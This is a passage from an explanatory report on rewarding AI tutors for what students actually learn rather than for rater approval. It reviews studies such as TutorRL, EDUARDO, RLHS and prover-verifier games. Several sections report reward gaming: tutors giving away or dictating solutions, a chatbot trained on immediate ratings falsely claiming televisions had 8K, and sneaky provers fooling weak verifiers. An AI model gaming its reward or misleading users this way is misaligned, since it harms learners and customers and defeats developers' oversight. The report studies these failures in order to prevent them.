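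In another task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some of the data behind the forecasts and asked the readers which forecasts were reliable. Explanations cut the share of unreliable forecasts that readers caught from 30 to 15 percent, but raised the share of reliable ones they accepted from 95.0 to 98.3 percent. Their d-prime, which measures how well they told the two kinds apart, was about 1.1 with or without explanations, so they seem to have become more lenient. Human readers might react differently, and all the forecasts concerned one household. But a developer who uses models as raters needs to know how models behave, and these two accepted more forecasts when a fluent text came with them.

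### Feeling that one has learned

Asking learners whether a lesson taught them something seems more promising than asking whether they liked it. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared how much students learned in Harvard physics courses with how much they felt they had learned. The 149 students swapped between two formats, so each served as their own comparison. One class was a lecture, and in the other they tried problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. Both versions used the same handouts and solutions.

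Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active classes than after the lectures, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower, equivalent to a drop from the middle to about the 29th percentile. Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the effort of working on problems for a sign of poor learning, and that smooth lectures gave them a false sense of understanding. If a tutoring assistant had been trained on these students' ratings, the training would have favoured lecturing.

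Evidence from other studies is mixed on how general this is. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. The classes were not assigned at random. In a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. These students had at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better at judging their own learning. The subject may also have mattered.

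Raters who only read a tutoring conversation are in a worse position to judge learning than any of these students, because they neither do the work nor take a test. Suppose one assistant gives the coat's price, 120 euros, in its first reply, and another asks three questions that lead the student to work it out herself. Both conversations end with the right answer, and a rater can easily see that the second took longer. The transcript doesn't show whether either student could now find last year's rent from this year's.

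## Can a model be trained on what its student can do afterwards?

A developer can test the student after a lesson and reward the tutor for the result, instead of asking raters whether the lesson looks good. Training takes tens of thousands of lessons, far more than real classrooms could supply, so researchers usually have a second language model play the student, talk with the tutor and then take the test. Training makes the tutor more likely to write the kinds of messages that led to good results, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

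### Testing the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutoring model that later work calls TutorRL. The training repeats these steps:

1. The simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, gets a mathematics problem. It either attempts the problem or waits for the tutor to begin.
2. The tutor and the student exchange up to 16 messages.
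3. The student answers the same problem several times with the whole conversation in view. The share of right answers, s, is the tutor's basic reward.
4. Another language model judges whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. If any judgment is negative, the tutor loses a penalty, λ.
5. The tutor holds eight conversations about each problem. Training makes its messages in the better-scoring conversations more likely and those in the others less likely.

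The reward is therefore s if the judge accepts the conversation and s − λ if the judge rejects it. In the example of the coat that costs 84 euros after a 30 percent reduction, a student who is told that the original price was 120 euros can copy the number and will be right nearly every time, so s is about 1. If guiding questions lead to a right answer 60 percent of the time, then without a penalty the tutor earns about 1 by telling and 0.6 by asking. With a penalty of 0.75, the tutor earns about 0.25 by telling if the judge rejects the conversation.

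But if the questions work only 20 percent of the time, telling still earns slightly more reward than asking. If the judge catches every giveaway, telling earns more whenever questions succeed less often than 1 − λ. A moderate penalty therefore still gives the tutor an incentive to give away the answers to the hardest problems.

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in problems solved | Gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
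| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nearly nine conversations out of ten. A penalty of 0.75 mostly stopped this, but the share of problems solved fell by about 11 points. With a penalty of 1.0, the tutor gave away more solutions and fewer problems were solved than with 0.75 or 1.25, so results probably vary a lot between training runs. Tutors trained with low penalties also gave answers away in pieces, for instance by asking "2+3=?".

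The rise in problems solved does not show how much the student learned, because the student could copy from the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would take a later test of transfer, and that they did not try the tutor with real students.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test in a training method they call EDUARDO. After the conversation, the student gets a new problem that requires the same approach. For example, a lesson on the coat might be followed by a question about last year's rent. The student can still see its own messages, but sees "(hidden)" in place of everything the tutor wrote.

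Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the new problems by rewriting existing ones with different numbers or a different story. In one pair, the original problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the new one uses 34,034 instead. Gemini then tried to solve each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the problem only if Gemini's answer matched the intended one, which left 8,671 pairs.

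The student, again Llama 3.1 8B, attempts the new problem 16 times before any lesson and 16 times after it. The tutor's reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the student makes:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the student improves

gain = after − before, otherwise

If the student is right 25 percent of the time before the lesson and 55 percent after it, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. A student who starts at 70 percent needs to reach only 82 percent for the same gain. The formula therefore doesn't favour problems on which the student starts low and has more room to improve. With 16 attempts, chance would typically shift the measured gain in the first example by about 0.17, but each training step averages over 256 conversations.

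A conversation earns this reward only if it meets two pass-or-fail conditions, which a language model judges by majority vote:

- **No false statements.** The tutor must not say anything incorrect, confirm a wrong step or leave a student's mistake standing at the end.
- **No solution handover.** Besides giving the answer or leaving only a trivial step, this rules out naming the key method before the student has made an attempt, even in the form of a question.

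A conversation that fails either condition receives a reward of −0.2, however much the student improved. The tutor may demonstrate the method on a different problem, so it can still give novices some of the worked examples they need. Long messages also reduce the reward. If all the tutor's messages run to 300 tokens, twice the allowance, a gain of 0.40 yields a reward of only 0.20.

The definition of handover matters when comparing studies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave away the solution in 29 percent of conversations. In Macina and colleagues' test, the same model did so in 93 percent, and TutorRL did so in 83 percent. The studies also used different prompts and judges, but a handover rate that is low by one paper's standard clearly need not be low by another's.

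### Telling earned as much as teaching

Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem should make giving away the answer pointless, since knowing that the answer was 120 euros doesn't help the student work out last year's rent. To check this, Macina and colleagues trained versions of their smallest tutor, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), leaving out one part of the method each time.

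| Version of the tutor | Student's gain | Handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, but the student gained almost as much. Rewarding only the student's learning did not distinguish teaching from giving the answer, even when the student was tested on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. Adding the conditions did, because they penalized the tutor for giving away the solution.

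The 13 percent in the third row is misleading. That version often used up its allowance on private reasoning, so 27 percent of its messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't reveal anything. The experiment used one model size and one training run per version, so the small differences in gain mean little. The difference between 31 and 61 percent is much too large to come from the choice of test problems, though another training run might give different figures.

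Telling the student the solution can still help because the student's own messages are kept. If the tutor writes out the solution and the student replies "so 0.70 × p = 84, and p = 120", the method is in the student's notes. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors give the answer and ask the student to repeat it. The condition on false statements now also rejects such dictation. According to the paper, the student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it works out the answer or copies it.

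Some of the student's gain occurs with hardly any tutoring. Before training, the smallest tutor model sent empty messages 70 percent of the time, and the student still gained 0.10. Writing out an attempt at a similar problem probably helps the student with the next one, whatever the tutor says. In a proper comparison, the student would write notes without any tutor, so that the tutor gets credit only for what it adds.

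### What the tutor took up and what it dropped

Macina and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter tutor and classified its messages before and after training. Requests for justification rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent of its moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 percent. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent, and answers given to the student fell from 15.5 to 2.2 percent.

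In one example, a student has to decide which of two number sequences is arithmetic. The untrained model explains that Katie's sequence adds 2 each time while Tom's multiplies by 2. The trained model asks the student what the key difference is, and the student gives the explanation. This fits the reward, because only reasoning the student writes down is available in the test.

Both conditions penalise giving answers, so the fall in supplied answers is unsurprising. The rise in requests for justification is more interesting because the reward does not include them. Macina and colleagues describe this as something the model discovered, but the tutor's instructions during training contained a strong hint, which was that students remember best what they choose, work out and "put into their own words".

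The trained tutor never set independent work. This is a serious flaw, because a student whose tutor always asks the next question may never learn to choose the next step herself. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one and ended with a test. Training on lessons that cover several problems, with less help each time, might reward the tutor for letting the student work alone.

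Encouragement stayed rare, at about 2 percent of the tutor's moves. The simulated student does not get discouraged and leave, so training does not reward the tutor for encouraging it.

### Scores for teaching style

The student's gain was too similar across tutors to rank them, so Macina and colleagues base their claims about quality mostly on other tests. One of these is *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), whose seven tasks include solving problems, finding a student's mistake and writing the tutor's next message. The benchmark scores these messages with a reward model trained to rate questions and hints above giving away the answer.

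The benchmark shows that being good at mathematics is not enough to teach it well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88 percent of the problems, but the reward model rated its messages above a human teacher's only 6 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B solved 70 percent, and its messages were rated above the teacher's 61 percent of the time.

On dialogues from the MathDial dataset, EDUARDO raised the smallest tutor's win rate against human teachers from 30 to 78 percent, and the largest tutor's from 82 to 89 percent. Leaving out any one part of the method lowered the smallest tutor's rate to between 56 and 65 percent. But on real dialogues from Eedi, the British mathematics platform, the largest tutor's rate fell slightly, from 84 to 82 percent.

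These scores measure teaching style. Since the training penalised giving away the answer and the benchmark gives hints higher scores, some of the improvement was almost guaranteed. Beating the human messages is also less impressive than it sounds, because many of the tutors in MathDial just ask the student to try again.

A good prompt can produce much of the same style. In another test, a judge scored simulated conversations from 0 to 1 on how well each tutor guided the student. With a plain prompt, the trained tutor scored 0.96 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.83. When the prompt described the scoring criteria, both scored 0.98, and Claude did better at pushing the student to reason rigorously (0.92 against the trained tutor's 0.67). The trained tutor's main advantages are that it teaches this way without special instructions and uses much less hidden reasoning, so it can reply faster.

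### Predicting the student's next answer

A developer can also reward each message separately, without waiting for a test at the end. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicts whether a student's next reply will be correct. They collected several possible tutor messages for each point in a dialogue. They scored each message by averaging the predicted chance of a correct reply with GPT-4o's rating of the message's teaching quality. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring messages.

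The trained tutor's messages had an average predicted chance of 65 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o's and 45 percent for the human tutors'. The trained tutor achieved the higher chance mainly by asking easier questions. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's teaching about as highly as its own.

In one dialogue, a seller buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars per half dozen, and the student has miscalculated the profit. GPT-4o worked out that the profit on half a dozen was 5 dollars and told the student to recalculate the total. The predicted chance that the student would reply correctly was 59 percent. The trained tutor asked only for 50 divided by 2, which raised the predicted chance to 84 percent. Both messages scored 10 out of 10 for teaching, so the trained tutor's message ranked higher only because of this prediction.

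Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, and here the trained tutor gave away less than GPT-4o did. But a student can complete a step such as halving 50 without understanding profit. A reward based only on her next reply doesn't measure whether she can put the steps together, so it can favour questions that are too easy to teach much.

Two university students also ranked the messages by how likely they were to lead to a correct reply. On average they ranked the trained tutor's messages highest, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship) and agreed hardly any better with the prediction model's. Scarlatos and colleagues had no real students to check the rankings against, and GPT-3.5 had played the student in the dialogues they used.

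### Simulators trained on real people's records

A simulated student might be more realistic if it were trained on data from real people. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on the records of chess players, English learners and mathematics students. They first trained one model per subject on many people's records, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals.

In chess, the simulators predicted a player's move 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 23.2 percent for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model told to imitate the same player. In mathematics, they predicted the student's chosen answer 63.8 percent of the time, only slightly better than GPT-5.4's 61.2 percent.

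After reading a tutor's guidance, the simulators also corrected a mistake about 91 percent of the time in chess and 92 percent in mathematics, compared with 72 and 71 percent for GPT-5.4. This does not show that the simulators respond as people do, because a language model wrote the guidance for these two subjects after the fact and the real players and students never saw it. A simulator that followed every hint would score 100 percent on this measure, though no real class would follow every hint.

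Yang and colleagues then used the general chess simulator to train a tutor. The tutor comments on a real player's bad move, the simulator chooses a new move, and the chess program Stockfish measures the improvement. Competitive players rated messages from the trained tutor and two other tutors.

| Tutor | No misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.7% | 2.99 |
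| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 |

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the more realistic student. The StudentSim reward also scored teaching style and penalised messages that misdescribed the board. The GPT-5.4 reward did neither, so the penalty alone might explain the gain in accuracy. As in TutorRL, the simulator retried the same position with the tutor's message in view, so a tutor could earn a reward by naming the best move. The raters judged the messages, and nobody tested whether players who read them got better at chess.

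### Do simulated students learn as people do?

All these tutors learned from simulated students, which may not behave like people. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox" in which developers train models to be capable, then ask them to act like learners who know only part of a subject. A model that knows how to find the coat's original price may write "I'm confused" and then understand the first hint faster than a confused person would.

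*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using online conversations between tutors and middle school students on Eedi. At each point, the simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the real one. The middle column of the table shows how often the two messages did the same kind of thing, such as giving an answer or asking for information. The last column covers only cases where the real student made a mistake.

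| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, also given a summary of this student's behaviour | 51.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real conversations | 66.7% | 6.6% |
| The same model, trained further on the comparison scores | 68.4% | 5.3% |

The instructions in the first row came almost unchanged from the TutorRL project. GPT-4.1 almost never made the student's mistake when given these instructions, and the prompted models generally gave correct answers too often. Training on real conversations helped models match students' style and behaviour, but hardly helped them match students' mistakes. Even a model that had read a summary of what the student would do missed more than four out of five mistakes.

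This is a strict test, because even a real student might not give the same answer twice, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulator would score. A tutor in training needs simulated students to make realistic mistakes more than it needs them to reproduce a particular child's mistake at a particular moment. But a tutor can't learn to correct a common misconception if its simulated students rarely have it.

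The student in EDUARDO is a fairly weak model that isn't told to act confused, so its mistakes are real. But they are a language model's mistakes, and Macina and colleagues acknowledge that such a model lacks a child's misconceptions, emotions and limited working memory. The model's parameters also never change. It "learns" only by having more useful text in its context, so deleting its notes would erase the whole lesson. A person can still remember a method after losing her notes, or keep the notes and not understand them.

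For training a tutor, the most important question is whether different kinds of help change the simulated student as they would change a person. There is reason to doubt that they do. In the Turkish trial, students who could get answers from GPT Base did worse on the exam than students who had practised alone. EDUARDO's simulated student gained about as much from a tutor that handed over 61 percent of solutions as from one that handed over 31 percent. The two studies used different tasks and tests, but if copying harms real students and not simulated ones, the reward doesn't account for that harm, and the condition against handover has to make up for this defect in the simulated student.

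Adak and colleagues list other ways in which simulation can make a tutor look better than it is. For example, teachers have found simulated students unrealistically attentive, and a simulator and a judge may share biases. EDUARDO's developers reduced the risk of shared biases by using a judge from a different company for their final tests. But in the simulated conversations where their tutor scored 0.96 for guidance, Google models played both the student and the judge.

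### Choosing practice problems for real students

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related approach on real students and gave them an exam without AI. They ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which tended not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

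The algorithm describes a student with three numbers: how well she starts, how well she could eventually do, and how fast she learns. After each problem, it updates these numbers based on how many serious attempts she needed and whether she asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers, both of which a language model judges. It then simulates many sequences of problems, chooses the one with the best predicted result, and gives her the first problem in it. So the algorithm also relies on a simulated student, but a very simple one that it keeps correcting with the real student's work.

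The course ended with a written exam taken without digital devices. Students whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (plausible range 0.02 to 0.28), enough to move the median student to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

Chung and colleagues estimate that the average gain is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling. That conversion uses typical yearly progress across whole school systems, so it is a poor guide to gains from a short course in a new subject. The researchers analysed results for 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled, leaving out those who had dropped out, been flagged for cheating or followed a version of the course that was not comparable. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many students they lost.

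Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the students with personalised problems spent more time on the platform and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. Statistically, the extra time accounts for nearly the whole gain. But the researchers did not assign that time at random, so it may partly reflect motivation rather than explain the higher scores.

The algorithm only chose the next problem for students, which is similar to setting the independent work that EDUARDO's tutor stopped setting. The trial is therefore good evidence for choosing practice by its predicted effect on learning. It does not show whether training can improve explanations in the same way, because both groups used the same chatbot.

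Training explanations directly on exam results would be much harder. A typical EDUARDO run uses about 25,600 conversations and 410,000 test answers, while the Taipei course produced 770 exam results in five months. But a trial of that size could compare two finished tutors, with about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. EDUARDO with and without its two conditions would be a good first pair. The simulated student gained almost equally from both, so the trial could reveal a difference in real students' learning that the simulation had missed.

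## How could human raters reward teaching without rewarding persuasion?

Exam results come in too slowly to train on directly, but a developer can ask its paid raters for something more useful than an opinion. Raters could decide whether an explained answer is right, solve a new problem without looking at the explanation, or wait to rate advice until they know how it turned out. Training then favours whatever the task measures, so the developer also has to consider how an assistant could score well without teaching anyone.

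### Asking raters what they like

Raters usually read an answer with its explanation and score it, or compare two and pick the better one. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it rewards persuasion when raters can't check what they read.

The two replies about the coat with a 20 percent discount and a 25 percent voucher show where the ranking changes. Text A only states that the total discount is 40 percent, while text B shows the multiplication and explains when the answer would be wrong. The table uses the same invented figures as before and is based on the assumption that raters approve whatever readers would accept. The last column is text B with an added warm sentence telling the shopper that the calculation is certain.

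| How the developer scores the text | Text A | Text B | Text B with the confident sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, if 50% of answers are right | 76.0% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Approval, if 95% of answers are right | 79.6% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| Acceptance gap | 8 points | 45 points | 27 points |
| Unaided test | 41% | 55% | 52% |

Text A gets more approval than text B however accurate the assistant is, because readers of text A accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Text B ranks higher if the developer scores the acceptance gap or the unaided test instead. When the assistant is very accurate, the version with the confident sentence gets more approval than either text. That sentence barely changes scores on the unaided test, but it lowers the acceptance gap by 18 points.

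A rater who sees texts A and B side by side might well choose B, because comparing them shows what A leaves out. Users normally see only one reply, so they can't make that comparison.

### Asking raters which answers are right

Raters could instead judge a batch of explained answers, some of them wrong, without knowing which. An explanation earns 1 when a rater accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. If a is the share of right answers that raters accept, b is the share of wrong answers they accept, and half the answers are right, the average reward is:

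½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

The last bracket is the acceptance gap. A text that only makes people say yes more often raises both a and b, so the two effects cancel.

The effects cancel only if right and wrong answers have equal total weight. Otherwise text A would beat text B whenever the assistant is very accurate. The developer of such an assistant therefore has to collect extra mistakes, for instance by sampling many answers to hard questions, or give each mistake more weight.

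An assistant could still earn this reward without teaching anything, by hedging on doubtful answers. Raters who expect many mistakes will also check more carefully than users, who see mostly right answers, so the measured gap probably overstates how well the text protects users. And if the developer plants the mistakes, training may make planted mistakes easy to spot but not the assistant's own.

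Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this scheme in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Volunteers on a research website read short texts and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. With each text, they saw a list of features to look for, written by a language model, that gave no verdict. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, although the models themselves were good at the task. The volunteers answered "AI" for 41.2 percent of the AI texts and 38.8 percent of the human ones.

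The researchers used these decisions to train a small program that predicts how people will respond to a given text and explanation. It predicted individual decisions correctly 71.0 percent of the time, close to an estimated ceiling of 72.9 percent for any program that doesn't know who is answering. They then trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations. Apart from a small penalty for length, its reward depended on q, the predicted chance that a reader decides correctly:

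reward = 1 + ln q, but never less than −5

An explanation scores 0.89 if it gives readers a 90 percent chance of being right, 0.31 if it leaves them guessing, and −1.30 if it gives them only a 10 percent chance. Misleading readers therefore lowers the score far more than helping them raises it.

In a randomised experiment, people who read the trained model's explanations correctly judged whether a text was AI-written 63.7 percent of the time, 8 to 12 points better than with explanations from other methods. Those methods included rewarding the model for its own correct verdicts and training it on an AI judge's preferences. If half the texts were AI-written, people reading the trained model's explanations judged AI-written texts to be AI-written about 27 points more often than they did human-written texts.

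This is good evidence that training on predicted human decisions can improve real ones, but it doesn't show that people learned to recognise AI writing. The model can usually tell who wrote a text, so a tip such as "look for the evenly balanced sentences" may just reveal the model's answer, and people who follow it will be right only when the model is. To distinguish this from teaching, the developer would have to give the texts that the model misjudges as much weight as those it judges correctly.

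### Testing raters with the text removed

The developer can also take the explanation away and give the rater a new problem that needs the same method, such as a share price that falls by 20 percent and then rises by 25 percent. The explanation's score is the proportion of raters who solve the new problem. Believing that the coat's discount is 40 percent doesn't help a rater work out the share price.

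This scheme is expensive. Suppose half of all readers pass a one-question test after the current explanation, and a developer wants to detect a rise to 55 percent. The number of people needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. Larger differences take fewer people to detect, so about 200 per version would be enough to tell text A from text B. Detecting the harm from the confident sentence, which lowers the score from 55 to 52 percent, would take more than 4,000 per version. Longer tests need fewer people. With ten questions per person, about 440 people per version could detect the five-point rise, if one person's answers correlate at 0.2.

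A developer can afford to test people this way when comparing two finished assistants, but not when scoring each of the tens of thousands of texts that training produces. Testing people a week later would give better evidence of learning, but some wouldn't come back, and training would have to wait for the results. Adak and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in training tutors, where frequent rewards are easy to learn from but easy to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to learning but noisy. Developers therefore look for cheaper substitutes.

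*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured how much people learned from reading science news. Thirty undergraduates answered six questions on each of 30 research topics, read a text about the topic, and answered the same questions again without looking back at the text. Median scores rose from below 20 percent to about 80 percent after a news article and about 78 percent after the research paper's abstract. Posts on X produced much smaller gains. The researchers used these results to calibrate a simulated reader, then used it to select among AI-written articles. In a second study with people, readers of the selected articles answered more questions correctly than readers of articles from a strong standard method.

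Readers answered the same questions before and after reading, so they knew what to look for, and the test measured memory and comprehension but not transfer. A model trained on this score could do well by stating the six answers prominently and leaving out everything else.

Using new problems makes such teaching to the test harder but doesn't prevent it. If every lesson on discounts leads to a question about two successive percentages, the assistant can earn the full reward by teaching the rule "multiply what is left". The shopper may then multiply even when the shop takes both discounts off the original price. Test writers should include problems where the method doesn't apply and keep the test problems out of the assistant's training data.

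### Rating after the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the satisfaction rating but changed when raters give it. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. If the shopper rates the chatbot right after the conversation, she must guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can earn a better rating by raising her hopes.

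In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater scores the chatbot's response after a language model has simulated the outcome of the rater's decision. The simulation can leave out the chatbot's claims, in which case a false claim can make a product sound better but can't improve the simulated outcome. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote.

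The language model Llama 3.1 70B simulated the raters during training. Afterwards, 200 people used a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings with hindsight. The benefit in the table is −1 for a product that lacks the feature the person needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
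| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one of them left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the other correctly said that none did.

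The improvement also carried over to other tasks, although the training had covered only shopping. On a benchmark of invented or false statements, the chatbot scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Ratings given in hindsight can miss some failures. People who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so their ratings would not penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. Hindsight ratings alone also don't reward teaching, since a customer can end up with the right television and still know nothing about televisions.

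A developer could first tell raters whether the answer was right and how they did on a new problem, then ask how much the explanation had helped. Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, because the ratings people gave after its test matched their results to some extent.

### Marking against a teaching rubric

Experienced teachers can assess a lesson without waiting for its effects. In Google's *LearnLM* (2024), education experts played students in conversations with AI tutors, and other experts assessed the transcripts against 29 statements, including "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly" and "The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes."

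Google used this rubric to evaluate the finished model. In training, raters instead marked how closely each reply followed written instructions about teaching, such as guiding the student without revealing the answer. A reward model then learned from their marks. Google chose this approach so that teachers and developers could specify the behaviour themselves, since good tutoring differs between subjects, ages and cultures. The reward therefore encourages good teaching only to the extent that the instructions describe it well.

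The experts who read the transcripts preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on, but those who had played the students had no substantial preference. A larger comparison by the same team, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), produced a similar split. The 189 educators who played students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, while experts who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator described ChatGPT-4o as a poor tutor that a lazy student would have loved.

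So the same conversations produce different rewards depending on whether the developer asks the participants or experts who read them. The experts may well be right, since the Harvard physics students also learned more from the classes in which they felt they were learning less. But expert ratings are not test results either, and the LearnLM team acknowledges that it is unclear how well rubric scores translate into learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* offers some support, because students did at least as well with LearnLM as with human tutors, though a person checked every message.

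An assistant can also satisfy parts of a rubric through form alone. LearnLM's rubric rewards bullet points, encouragement and questions, and a tutor could ask "What do you notice about the price?" in every lesson without helping anyone. The rubric also penalises withholding information unproductively, which should limit pointless questions, but a reviewer has to guess from the transcript whether the withholding was unproductive for that student.

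### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training can also reward checkable solutions by using a weaker model, rather than human raters, as the checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them.

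To prevent this, they trained two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that do so.
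3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

A solution that is less convincing than average gets a reward of −1. If it is more convincing than average, the reward is the amount by which it exceeds the average if the solution fits the role, and minus that amount if it doesn't. So when a solution in the helpful role is wrong and more convincing than average, the penalty grows with how convincing it is.

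Without new sneaky solutions to learn from, the verifier is easy to exploit. The researchers also trained provers only to convince a verifier a thousandth of their size. Until the fourth round, these provers could still earn high scores while getting more than 80 percent of the problems wrong. Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that people found hard to follow.

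Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and more of them were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a gap known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60 percent correct for the first model and 80 percent for the second.

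Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check, without changing the answer. Their system got 56.9 percent of problems right, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver alone and 22.3 percent for their version of the older method. They used small, old models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people. They also note that the older method may have done badly partly because its model had no room to reason before writing. Still, the result supports keeping a model's own reasoning separate from the lesson it writes for the user.

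Solutions that are easy to check should widen the acceptance gap, at least for readers who check them. They don't necessarily teach, because a reader may confirm each line of a calculation without seeing how she could have found it herself. Both methods also need problems with known answers, so they can't verify what a particular shop's voucher allows.

### Experts for truth, novices for learning

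The clear but false lesson that taught the shopper to add the two percentages could score well under several of these schemes, because novices can't be expected to see that it is wrong. Experts should therefore check the answer, the steps and any general rule, and set the test.

Experts are much less useful than novices for measuring what an explanation teaches, because they have little left to learn. Suppose an explanation teaches the method to half of the people who don't already know it. If 20 percent of novices could solve the problem beforehand, 60 percent can afterward, and detecting that change would take just over 20 novices per version. If 90 percent of experts could solve it beforehand, only 95 percent can afterward, and detecting that change would take about 430 experts per version. Experts may also fill in missing steps without noticing, and they can reject wrong answers that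 most users would accept, so their acceptance gap makes an explanation look safer than it is.

The novice raters should resemble the people who will use the assistant, since an explanation that works for mathematics graduates may be useless to other shoppers. A rater who has judged fifty discount problems probably knows the method already, however good or bad the next explanation is, so the developer needs new raters for each topic or a short test beforehand to check what they know.

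### Language models in place of learners

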